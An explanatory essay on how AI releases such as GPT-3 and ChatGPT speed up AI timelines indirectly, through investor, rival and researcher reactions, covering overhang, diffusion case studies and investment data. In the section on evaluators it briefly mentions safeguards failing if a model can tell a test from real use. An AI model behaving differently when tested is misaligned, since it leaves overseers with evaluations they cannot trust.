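# How AI demonstrations, investment surges and competitor responses bring AI timelines forward

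## What it means for AI scaling to bring dates forward indirectly

An AI system has an indirect effect on AI development when investors, rival companies, researchers or governments react to it in ways that change when more advanced AI arrives. Its direct effect comes from what the developer gains by building it, which is a trained model and the knowledge of how to train the next one. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is a common example of an indirect effect. Its direct effect was modest because OpenAI trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions, apart from slight differences in data collection (OpenAI, 2022). The underlying language model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had already finished training in early 2022.

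OpenAI had not expected such a large reaction to ChatGPT. Staff bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). More than a million people used it within five days. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported that beta testers had shown little enthusiasm and that OpenAI released the chatbot almost as a last resort. Within two months, Google had reportedly declared an internal "code red" and Microsoft had announced up to $10 billion of new capital for OpenAI. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users by January 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

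Close observers of the field disagreed about why such a small technical step had this result. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that rate well. In the discussion under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he gave more weight to the conversational format and easy public access than to the technique. He thought ChatGPT mattered because most people's picture of language models had fallen far behind what the models could already do. A critic in the same discussion replied that RLHF had made the product viable, and pointed to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. But he too thought that the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT had needed little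 computing power.

### Scaling, timelines and overhang

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scaling means increasing training compute, generally along with model size and the amount of data. Better algorithms achieve more with the same compute, so researchers also speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Compute-centric forecasting models are based on the assumption that effective compute determines what AI can do.

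An AI timeline is the date when AI is expected to reach a given level of capability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. An action's timeline cost is how much earlier it makes that date, in days, months or years. It is called a cost because many of the people who coined such measures want more time to make AI safe, but someone who wants AGI sooner could count it as a benefit. Takeoff is the period from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, and it may be slow or fast.

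A hardware overhang is existing computing power that developers could quickly apply to AI but have not yet. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it in orders of magnitude of training compute. For example, if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP and a laboratory could carry out a 10²⁷ FLOP run within months, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. Capabilities could then jump as soon as someone decided to pay for the larger run.

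People disagree about early scaling because it may make progress smoother but also brings forward the arrival of advanced AI. Training larger models now uses up some of the overhang, which leaves less room for a sudden jump later. The earlier arrival comes partly from the developer's own work and partly from other people's reactions to it.

### OpenAI's argument for starting early

The best-known statement of the case for early scaling is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in February 2023. In a footnote, Altman considered four combinations of short or long timelines to AGI and slow or fast takeoff. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest. They thought short timelines would make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would leave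 more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

Altman's statement compresses the step about overhang, and readers on the forum LessWrong had trouble with it. One objected that it seemed backwards, because if AGI comes within a few years, developers will still have plenty of room to increase their compute, which is a large overhang. Another replied that if everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years while chips went on improving, AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop, and a great many people could build or copy it at once. The first reader agreed that the argument made sense on this reading, but did not necessarily accept its conclusion. Altman's claim therefore depends on comparing continued work with delay. It is less reassuring if AGI comes early because somebody finds a much better algorithm while most of the world's chips are being used for something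 else.

The argument also assumes that the supply of hardware grows independently of AI scaling. Lovely criticized this assumption in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, because Altman was trying to expand the supply of chips while warning about the danger of having too many idle. In a later comment on the essay's LessWrong copy, Lovely noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. A defender can reply that chips which AI developers buy and run at full capacity are not idle, so they add nothing to the overhang. That is true, but it abandons the assumption that early scaling uses up a fixed stock of hardware. If an impressive model persuades investors to pay for new chip factories, scaling itself increases the supply.

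One reader of Altman's statement on the Alignment Forum thought that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between developers, and that short timelines help coordination only if the people involved are trying to coordinate. In its text, OpenAI lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could lead it to change its plans for releasing models, and expects that slowing down at critical junctures will be important. But it does not weigh the danger of a race against the benefit of a smaller overhang. Three years later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) did not mention the overhang, and called for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development when needed.

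### The accounting

The pieces fit into one line:

timeline cost = direct effect + indirect effect − give-back

The direct effect comes from the developer's own compute and learning, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. The indirect effect comes from changes in what investors, rivals, researchers and governments do. Give-back is the part of the early speed-up that is later lost because progress becomes slower than it would have been. All three are measured against a counterfactual in which the developer had not acted, and they shrink to the extent that the action was replaceable, meaning that others would have done the same thing soon afterwards.

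It is convenient to express give-back as a share. Write $D$ and $I$ for the direct and indirect effects in days and $g$ for the share given back. Then

$$C = D + I - g(D + I) = (1 - g)(D + I).$$

The idea of a share comes from Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which discusses language model agents, programs that have a language model carry out a task in a series of steps. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. Early investment uses up the easy improvements, leaving fewer for later investors. He thought chips work in a similar way. If laboratories buy every available processor this year, they can train bigger models next year, but the step after that has to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more processors,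 and the one after that for new factories.

The smoothing argument relies on regaining some of the lost time later, when a day may be worth more. Christiano guessed that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers would then have dangerous behaviour to study. On those figures, losing one day now and regaining half a day later breaks even, although the date is still half a day earlier. Two people can therefore agree on how much an action shortened timelines and disagree about whether it did any harm.

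The size of $g$ depends on how progress responds to a pause or a jump. AI Impacts describes two simplified models of a leading laboratory that pauses its larger training runs and later resumes them. In the first, the laboratory catches up with an underlying curve, as if it had never paused. In the second, it continues at the old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. Applied to a laboratory that jumps ahead, the first model gives $g = 1$, because the curve eventually overtakes the jump and leaves no lasting gain, and the second gives $g = 0$. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere in between and does not claim to know where.

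Exponential growth on its own produces no give-back, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* pointed out. Suppose capability grows as $A e^{kt}$ and a breakthrough doubles it overnight. It then follows $2A e^{kt}$, which is the old curve moved earlier by $\ln 2 / k$, or one doubling time, so every later milestone arrives that much sooner. A positive $g$ requires some constraint on growth, such as a limited stock of easy ideas or the years it takes to build a factory.

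There is also no reason for $g$ to be the same for both effects. Christiano observes that it must average zero over all inputs to AI, since accelerating everything by one day moves the date by exactly one day. He puts $g$ above zero for software and spending specific to machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute. A negative $g$ means the early speed-up grows with time. So much of the speed-up may fade if the main reaction to a new model is that software companies hire more engineers. But if the main reaction is an earlier start on chip factories, the formula above, which uses one $g$ for both effects, will understate how far the date moves forward.

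### From a demonstration to an earlier date

The indirect effect starts with a demonstration, meaning any public sign of what AI can do, such as a paper, product release, benchmark result or evaluation. The demonstration changes people's beliefs, especially those that were furthest from the truth. Christiano argued that the people pushing AI forward already have a good sense of what their models can do, so news about capabilities mostly informs outsiders. But outsiders include the boards and investors who decide how much money the insiders get.

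Changed beliefs then affect where people invest and work. AI Impacts lists several of the ways this happens. Investors fund AI because they expect greater capabilities, companies with revenue have both the means and a reason to spend more, successful laboratories find it easier to hire and keep researchers, and an exciting system attracts newcomers to that line of research. Rival companies also start or enlarge their own programmes.

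Money and people bring the date forward only once they have turned into effective compute, meaning more chips used for training or better algorithms. Much of their effect can be lost at this step. In Christiano's view, developers in 2023 were already pushing hard enough to meet diminishing returns, because compute was scarce and new scientists take time to train, so each further wave of enthusiasm achieved less than the last. Frightening capabilities may also deter people from building such systems or lead to laws against them, which would make the indirect effect partly negative. AI Impacts judges that the feedback loops speed up progress on balance.

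### Why the terms do not separate cleanly

The direct and indirect effects are difficult to measure separately and report as shares, because the developer's own compute depends on money from customers and investors. According to documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI projected just under $30 million of revenue for 2022, the year it released ChatGPT, against $416 million of spending on computing and data. Revenue would cover about 7% of that bill, and investors had to cover most of the rest. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to attract customers and forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. Altman had written in another footnote that OpenAI gave up its original structure once it saw how much scaling mattered, because a nonprofit could not raise enough money.

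Suppose that subscribers to one model pay for a larger training run for the next. Under the definition above, the larger run is part of the indirect effect, because the subscriptions would not happen if everyone else's behaviour were held fixed. An analyst who treats a company and its revenue as one unit would call the same run direct, without disagreeing about the facts.

The split between direct and indirect effects can also depend on which is counted first. In an invented example, a developer's own learning would bring the date forward by 10 days if nobody reacted. The reactions alone would bring it forward by 15 days, for instance if another company had published an equally striking result and this developer had learned nothing. Together they bring it forward by 40 days, because people who already know how to use new money get more out of it. The indirect effect is 30 days (75% of the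 total) if the learning is counted first, but 15 days (37.5%) if the reactions are. The 15 days beyond what the two causes would produce separately exist only because both were present, and no measurement can assign them to one cause.

Overlapping credit causes a similar problem across a whole industry. In a discussion of how much investment ChatGPT had caused, Christiano listed other possible causes: the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the original release of GPT-3. If each gets credit for everything that would not have happened without it, the credits can add up to far more than the total investment. He later qualified this objection, noting that the variances have to add up, while effects are on the scale of their square roots. If yearly investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes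 could each move it by $10 billion, since $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$. There can therefore be many sizeable causes if they are independent, but a product release, the investment that follows it and a rival's response to both are plainly not independent.

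## What a demonstration tells other developers

A developer that publishes an impressive result helps its rivals even if it keeps the code and the trained model to itself. The rivals learn that the approach works, so they can commit to it instead of spreading their money over several that might fail. They also learn which design to copy and roughly how much compute to buy. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 is a well-studied example. OpenAI did not release the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, but the paper showed that a familiar design with 175 billion weights, trained on text with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. Four months earlier, OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws, formulas for how a language model's prediction errors shrink as its size, data and compute grow. GPT-3 showed that better predictions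 also brought useful abilities.

The fullest account of what happened next is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies Ben Cottier wrote in 2022. He spent about 500 hours on it, consulted some 30 experts and examined nine language models, including GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if its developers had used at least 10²³ FLOP to train it to predict text and if it used its whole network for every word.

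### Who could act on the information

Google and DeepMind, then separate laboratories with the same parent company, already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they had not realised how useful these models are and how predictably they improve with scale. Once they knew, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

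For most other developers, the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was a lack of compute, followed by a lack of engineering expertise. Cottier was 85% confident that for two years after the GPT-3 paper, every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with a university or state body. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but could not get enough processors and ended up with a 20-billion-parameter model. Meta produced the first successful deliberate replication, OPT-175B, which appeared 23 months after the GPT-3 paper and scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks.

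Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts (90% interval $15–130 million), and that Meta spent $6 million on its own model ($4–10 million). Better hardware explains much more of Meta's saving than its knowledge of what to build, since its chips were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. The final training run alone cost OpenAI an estimated $12 million and Meta $1.7 million, so both teams spent roughly four times the cost of their final run. These rough figures suggest that knowing what to build did little to reduce the share of Meta's spending that went on trial and error.

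Published details did save some money. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, because it could not afford to test alternatives on a model of that size. Cottier estimated that publishing all hyperparameters saves a replicator 8% of the total compute cost (range 1–20%).

### How early GPT-3 came

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected just before its release, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of the results from three methods.

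One method, with 30% of the weight, extrapolates the average compute used to train notable AI systems. Cottier read five trend lines off a public chart and noted when each would reach GPT-3's compute.

| Systems in the trend | Date the trend reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models since about 2010 | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models since about 2015 | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
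| All kinds of systems since about 2010 | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large systems only | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |
| All kinds of systems since about 2015 | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 25 months. The 75-month trend has a tenth of the weight but contributes 7.5 of those months, and without it the average would be about 19. Cottier also acknowledged the more basic problem that the trend lines describe average systems, while experts would have had the most expensive ones in mind.

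Cottier gave half of the weight to a method that tries to correct for this. Language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend for their date, as Google's chatbot Meena did in January 2020. So he looked for the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and found late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. He chose the factor of ten by looking at the chart, and the result depends heavily on it. The language trend rises by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, so it takes 1/0.8 years, or 15 months, to rise by a factor of ten. With a factor of three, GPT-3 would have been about ten months early instead of two.

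The remaining 20% rests on a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who told Cottier that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards large models about a year earlier than otherwise. This was an offhand remark from one person, and it concerned how much GPT-3 sped others up, not when they had expected it. Together the three methods give

$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}.$$

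The interval of 5 to 17 months is too narrow. Cottier gave each method a margin of ten months either way, which was the standard deviation of the trend-line dates after he left out the 75-month one. But about 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean, not 90%. Averaging the methods then reduced the margin to six months, which is right only if their errors are independent. Cottier noted that the two trend-based methods use the same data and that the interval should probably be wider.

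Even if the 11-month estimate were precise, it would measure OpenAI's own lead over the trend and would not show that everyone else moved forward by the same amount. Cottier thought OpenAI had this lead mainly because it was willing to pay for so much compute before Google and others were.

### The effect on DeepMind and Google

Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He began with the 11-month figure and adjusted it by judgement.

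Cottier's strongest evidence for an effect came from Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, who told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. But Irving also said that the people who worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, well before the GPT-3 paper. They wanted the models for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. GPT-3 therefore accelerated a project that DeepMind already had. Cottier also cited the safety researcher's remark about a year's acceleration, but the 11-month figure already included that remark, so it was counted twice.

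Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with language models, gave Cottier a reason to lower the estimate. Turc found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising, and thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale, but could not guess when. Cottier also thought that compute trends did not fully reflect the growing interest in language models at the top laboratories since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning. If his guess applies to Gopher, DeepMind would have finished training it around June 2021 without GPT-3, with a range from January 2021 to June 2022.

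Cottier used the same estimate of six months (1–18) for how long anyone else would have taken to discover the scaling laws or match GPT-3 if OpenAI had published neither. Nobody announced a comparable model until the South Korean company Naver presented HyperCLOVA a year after GPT-3, which is evidence for a long wait. A year is more than enough time to build such a model, so the projects behind comparable models probably started after GPT-3 became public. Cottier thought it less than 50% likely that a rival had a similar model in 2020 and held it back to avoid looking second, because the rival would probably have published an improved version within six months and nobody did. Gopher weakens that argument, since DeepMind trained it in 2020 and didn't publish it for a year.

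Cottier could not tell whether the acceleration came from inside knowledge before the release, from the paper or from the hype that followed, and Irving had not specified which he meant. At least two AI developers at leading laboratories had agreed in informal conversation that unpublished information sometimes leaks between laboratories. If rivals already knew about GPT-3 through such leaks, a quieter release would have changed little. If they reacted to the hype, limiting public access to the model might have slowed them more than withholding the paper.

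### Why attention came after the demos

OpenAI tried to keep the GPT-3 paper from attracting attention by writing it in a dull style, discussing the model's weaknesses and not publishing its usual blog post for major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak from 28 May to 11 July 2020, then rose to 36% before peaking in the week of 19 July.

By then OpenAI had let some outside programmers use GPT-3 through an API, which let their own software send text to the model and receive its answers. The programmers posted the results on Twitter. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI publication whose work Cottier drew on, collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost zero to about 900 tweets every three hours, and the most popular tweets showed the model writing working computer code. People who could not judge a table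 of benchmark scores could see at once that this was useful. ChatGPT's reception two years later followed a similar pattern.

Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most accelerated similar models, ahead of donated computing time and free software. This ranking fits smaller developers better than the leading laboratories. Cottier was very uncertain whether the publicity had influenced particular decisions at DeepMind or Google, where specialists could understand the GPT-3 paper without demos.

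### Diffusion cascades

Developers who try to catch up often publish tools, data and methods as they go, which helps the next group. Cottier called this a diffusion cascade. It begins with a closed model that only one developer has and nobody else fully knows how to produce. Others then work out the missing pieces, until someone can build an equivalent without the original developer's help.

OpenAI never published the software it used to train GPT-3. In 2021 researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere described how to divide such a training run among thousands of chips. They used Megatron-LM, free software that Nvidia had first published in 2019 for a model based on GPT-2. Meta, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the international project BigScience all used Megatron-LM for their own models. EleutherAI also assembled and published the Pile, a large collection of text, and Meta used part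 of it to train OPT-175B. Cottier rated several resources out of 5 for how much they had sped up diffusion. He gave specialised software a 5, details accumulated across research papers a 4, and open datasets and smaller open models a 3 each.

The cascade sped up followers more than leaders. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished its 20-billion-parameter model two months sooner (1–6 months) and Meta would have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner (1–6 weeks). Google and DeepMind had their own code. He was 90% confident that publishing code long after the original result speeds up the top developers' later models by no more than a month. He expected the weights of OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM to bring forward performance on particular tasks by only half a month (0–2 months), and not to significantly affect progress from larger training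 runs.

If the leading developers determine when advanced AI arrives, the insight that scaling works brought it forward more than all the tools and data that came later. The exception would be a newcomer that uses the cascade to catch up and then competes with the leaders. Cottier thought this possible, especially if a government paid for the compute.

### Delaying publication

The GPT-3 and Gopher papers both came out well after they could have. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and needed about three months to evaluate it and write the paper. The paper appeared seven months after training ended, which makes the delay about four months. DeepMind published Gopher a year after training it and, by similar reasoning, could have published it nine months sooner.

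An OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly because of concerns about AGI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". The staff member also described the strain of waiting, knowing a rival might publish first. Irving said that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm without further alignment work, and Cottier supposed that DeepMind had delayed the Gopher paper for the same reason.

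Cottier thought both delays had probably slowed diffusion significantly but did not estimate by how much. Delaying a paper by four months postpones the reaction to it by about four months at most, and by less if the news leaks or someone else finds the same result. Delays also make rivals look further behind than they are. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which matched GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, but did not publish the Gopher paper until 19 months after the GPT-3 paper.

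### How far open models lag

Cottier was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less about their language models in future. Since then, researchers have often measured diffusion by how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at three months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, it has found an average lag of four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly.

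The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. An analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong in 2026 found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. The gap it found was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1. The difference between public and private tests suggests that developers of open models partly train or tune their models on public test questions. Part of the difference may also come from how the private tests are run. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside companies, and faults in those services can lower the scores.

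These figures also depend on which models are compared. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) calculates that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51 on the index used. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to reach that score. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) objects that a single number does not show which capabilities the open models have matched.

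The 23-month lag for OPT-175B is the time one company took to replicate one model, while the current lags of three or four months are averages over many models and scores, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much faster diffusion has become. More importantly, a lag doesn't show how much the leader's example sped up a follower. A developer four months behind might have been four months behind anyway, because it had similar chips and read the same research, or it might have needed another year without the example. A reader told Cottier that the time others took to build similar models mattered less than how much earlier those projects happened because of GPT-3. Cottier answered with his six-month guess and stressed its uncertainty. Followers can also train their models on a leading model's answers, a method known as distillation, which gives them far more than the knowledge that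 something works.

### Whether evaluators should publish what they find

Independent evaluators also produce demonstrations when they test how dangerous or capable a model is and publish the results. Christiano's 2023 essay, written at the request of the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), defends publishing test tasks, results, descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and some details of how evaluators build agents from language models.

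Christiano argued that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security and other precautions. They may also rely on safeguards that fail, for example by assuming that a model cannot distinguish a test from real use. He expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. But impressive results may also speed up AI development by attracting investment and helping researchers see what to improve. Christiano estimated that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from this acceleration. He called the ratio a "wild guess" and did not derive it from separate estimates of the benefits and the harm.

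He thought the harm was small, partly because some of the lost time comes back later. He also thought that recent progress had come mostly from scale and efficiency, which do not require a detailed picture of what models can and cannot do. And he doubted that ideas for using models better depend on any one publication. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently found that it reasoned better when it wrote out its steps, and OpenAI staff had discussed the idea before training it.

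Christiano's claim that the people driving progress are the least sensitive to new information is hard to reconcile with Cottier's account of 2020, when Google and DeepMind had everything they needed except the insight. They can both be right, because they describe different periods. By 2023 the leading laboratories were already convinced that scaling worked, so they had less to learn from another test result than they had from GPT-3. Christiano's argument is weaker for a result that reveals a new approach.

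One reader feared that laboratories would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and suggested reporting only the best performance on each task, without naming the model. The evaluation team replied that it had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. Another reader argued that if members of the public are about to build a reckless agent, evaluators lose little by trying it first under controlled conditions, but they should not build a better one that nobody else would have tried.

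In a later online discussion, a critic of METR and similar groups raised a broader objection about elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools or further training. He argued that evaluators who elicit poorly miss capabilities and create unwarranted confidence, while those who elicit well and publish their methods do the developers' work for them. As evidence that elicitation matters, he pointed to the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, whose makers put great effort into the software around the model.

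Others replied that evaluators' work adds little to what developers do themselves. On a standard coding benchmark, Claude 4 Opus scored 67% with a very simple set-up and 74% with a better one. METR had worked hard on its own agents, which beat many commercial products on its tests, yet it gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better-trained models. This reply answers the concern about acceleration for coding, where companies already spend heavily, but it is less convincing for tasks they have neglected. After having Claude run a small shop, Anthropic thought that better prompts and business tools could have prevented many of Claude's mistakes. An evaluator who worked out and published those improvements would give developers methods they could use, as well as a score.

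## How releases draw in investment

A developer that knows a larger model will work still needs the money to build it. A release can bring in that money by changing what investors believe AI will be able to do, by earning revenue that pays for the next model, or by making companies afraid of being left behind. Investors who change their beliefs may fund a developer before it has sold anything. Revenue takes longer to build up, but it can keep paying for chips after investors lose interest. A company that fears falling behind may spend because its rivals do, even if it doubts that it will earn the money back.

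Beliefs, revenue and fear can all motivate a single investment, and no dataset separates them. Share prices are the best evidence of beliefs, and reported sales are the best evidence of revenue. Fear is the hardest to observe because researchers can only infer it from spending that beliefs and revenue do not seem to explain.

### What share prices show about beliefs

The most careful evidence that ChatGPT changed investors' beliefs comes from an event study, which looks for unusual share price movements just after a piece of news. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could help people do each of 19,265 work tasks more efficiently. They combined these judgements with employees' public profiles to estimate how exposed each listed US company's workforce was. They compared the most exposed fifth of companies with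 the least exposed fifth. Companies with low exposure included restaurant chains, retailers and delivery companies.

From 30 November to 14 December 2022, shares in the most exposed companies gained 0.44% more per day than shares in the least exposed, after adjustment for market-wide movements. Over the two weeks, this came to almost 5%. The daily difference was 0.35% under a stricter adjustment for other influences on share prices, and 0.38% when the researchers also left out technology companies. They found no significant difference just before or just after the two weeks, and the gain did not reverse over the next three months.

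These companies were potential users of AI, and their shares rose because investors expected them to save on labour. The study shows that investors quickly came to see the technology as useful, but it doesn't measure how much they invested in developing it. A higher share price also brings a company no cash unless it sells new shares. The researchers mention that the value of the chip designer Nvidia more than doubled between January and September 2023, but they do not estimate how much of that rise ChatGPT caused. They also could not repeat the analysis for GPT-4, released in March 2023, because an event study can only measure the effect of news that surprises investors, and they had long known that GPT-4 was coming.

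Later releases had smaller effects. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimated how closely each company's share price followed growth in AI use. They used data from January 2024 to April 2026 from OpenRouter, which connects users to more than 400 language models. When a leading developer released a model, shares that followed AI use most closely outperformed those that followed it least by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other influences reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. The first group also outperformed in weeks without a major release, by 0.34% a week, compared with 0.60% a week over all weeks. So investors seem to have revised their views gradually as well as in response to releases.

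Bond prices are harder to interpret. In theory, people who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined US government bonds around 47 model releases. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around releases of open-weight ones. The average change across all releases was close to zero. Yet forecasts of AGI's arrival date moved similarly around both kinds of release, so bond yields are a poor guide to how much investors' AI timelines changed.

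A release can also make investors expect less spending on AI. DeepSeek reported that training the base model behind R1 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while a widely cited estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between the market closes of 24 and 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) attributes much of the fall to fears that cheaper models would need fewer chips. Over the following eighteen months, people used more AI of all kinds, and demand for AI chips did not decline.

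The Chinese company Moonshot AI released another strong model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, but priced it much like the leading US models. This time Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6%, while those of the rival Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI needs and Kimi K3 as news about competition. He doesn't treat the share price changes as measures of the releases' effects, because companies were reporting earnings at both times and investors in July 2026 were also reacting to war between the United States and Iran.

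### Whether the funding was new

Funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The annual index counts private investment in AI companies, such as venture capital, using data from the firm Quid. Total private investment in AI fell by about 7% that year, to $96 billion, according to HPCwire's *Exciting Updates From Stanford HAI’s Seventh Annual AI Index Report* (2024), so funding for all other AI must have dropped from about $100 billion to $71 billion.

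The $22 billion increase in investment in generative AI may have been new money rather than money moved from other AI companies, even though funding for those companies fell by $29 billion. Private AI investment had already been falling before ChatGPT, and higher interest rates could have reduced it further in 2023 whatever OpenAI released. If funding for other AI companies would have fallen by $29 billion anyway, the increase for generative AI was new money. A comparison with start-ups outside AI could help test this. If funding for other AI companies fell no faster than funding for those start-ups, that would suggest little diversion within AI.

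The table shows private investment in billions of dollars. The totals come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which revises the 2023 total upwards. The generative AI figures come from successive editions of the report, including *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025).

| Year | All private AI investment | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | – |
| 2022 | 113.0 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 25.2 |
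| 2024 | 151.5 | 33.9 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 170.9 |

Money diverted from other kinds of AI cannot explain the figures for 2025. Investors put $173.8 billion into AI companies outside generative AI that year, more than they had put into all of AI in any earlier year. Some of the money may have come from other industries. But money that moves to language models from any other use, whether drug discovery software or property, adds to what their developers can spend. It brings advanced AI forward unless the work that lost funding would have contributed just as much.

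A few very large deals account for much of the growth. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 equalled 23% of that year's investment in generative AI. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, announced in January 2023, could account for up to 40% of the 2023 total, if Quid counted all $10 billion in that year. Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2025) warns that single deals can distort the annual totals and that Quid does not fully disclose its methods. The data also exclude much of what companies spend on their own research, chips and data centres.

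### Capital spending and revenue

The largest technology companies spend more on AI through their own capital budgets than venture investors put into start-ups. A chart reproduced by Stanford HAI, based on Citi research, shows the yearly capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Oracle more than doubling after ChatGPT's release. The four companies other than Oracle spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). These sums include warehouses and other projects unrelated to AI.

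Adding capital spending to the venture figures would be a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cautions against comparing such different kinds of spending. The same money can also appear in both. If investors give OpenAI $1 billion and OpenAI uses it to rent computers, the data centre's owner may already have counted the cost of those computers as capital spending.

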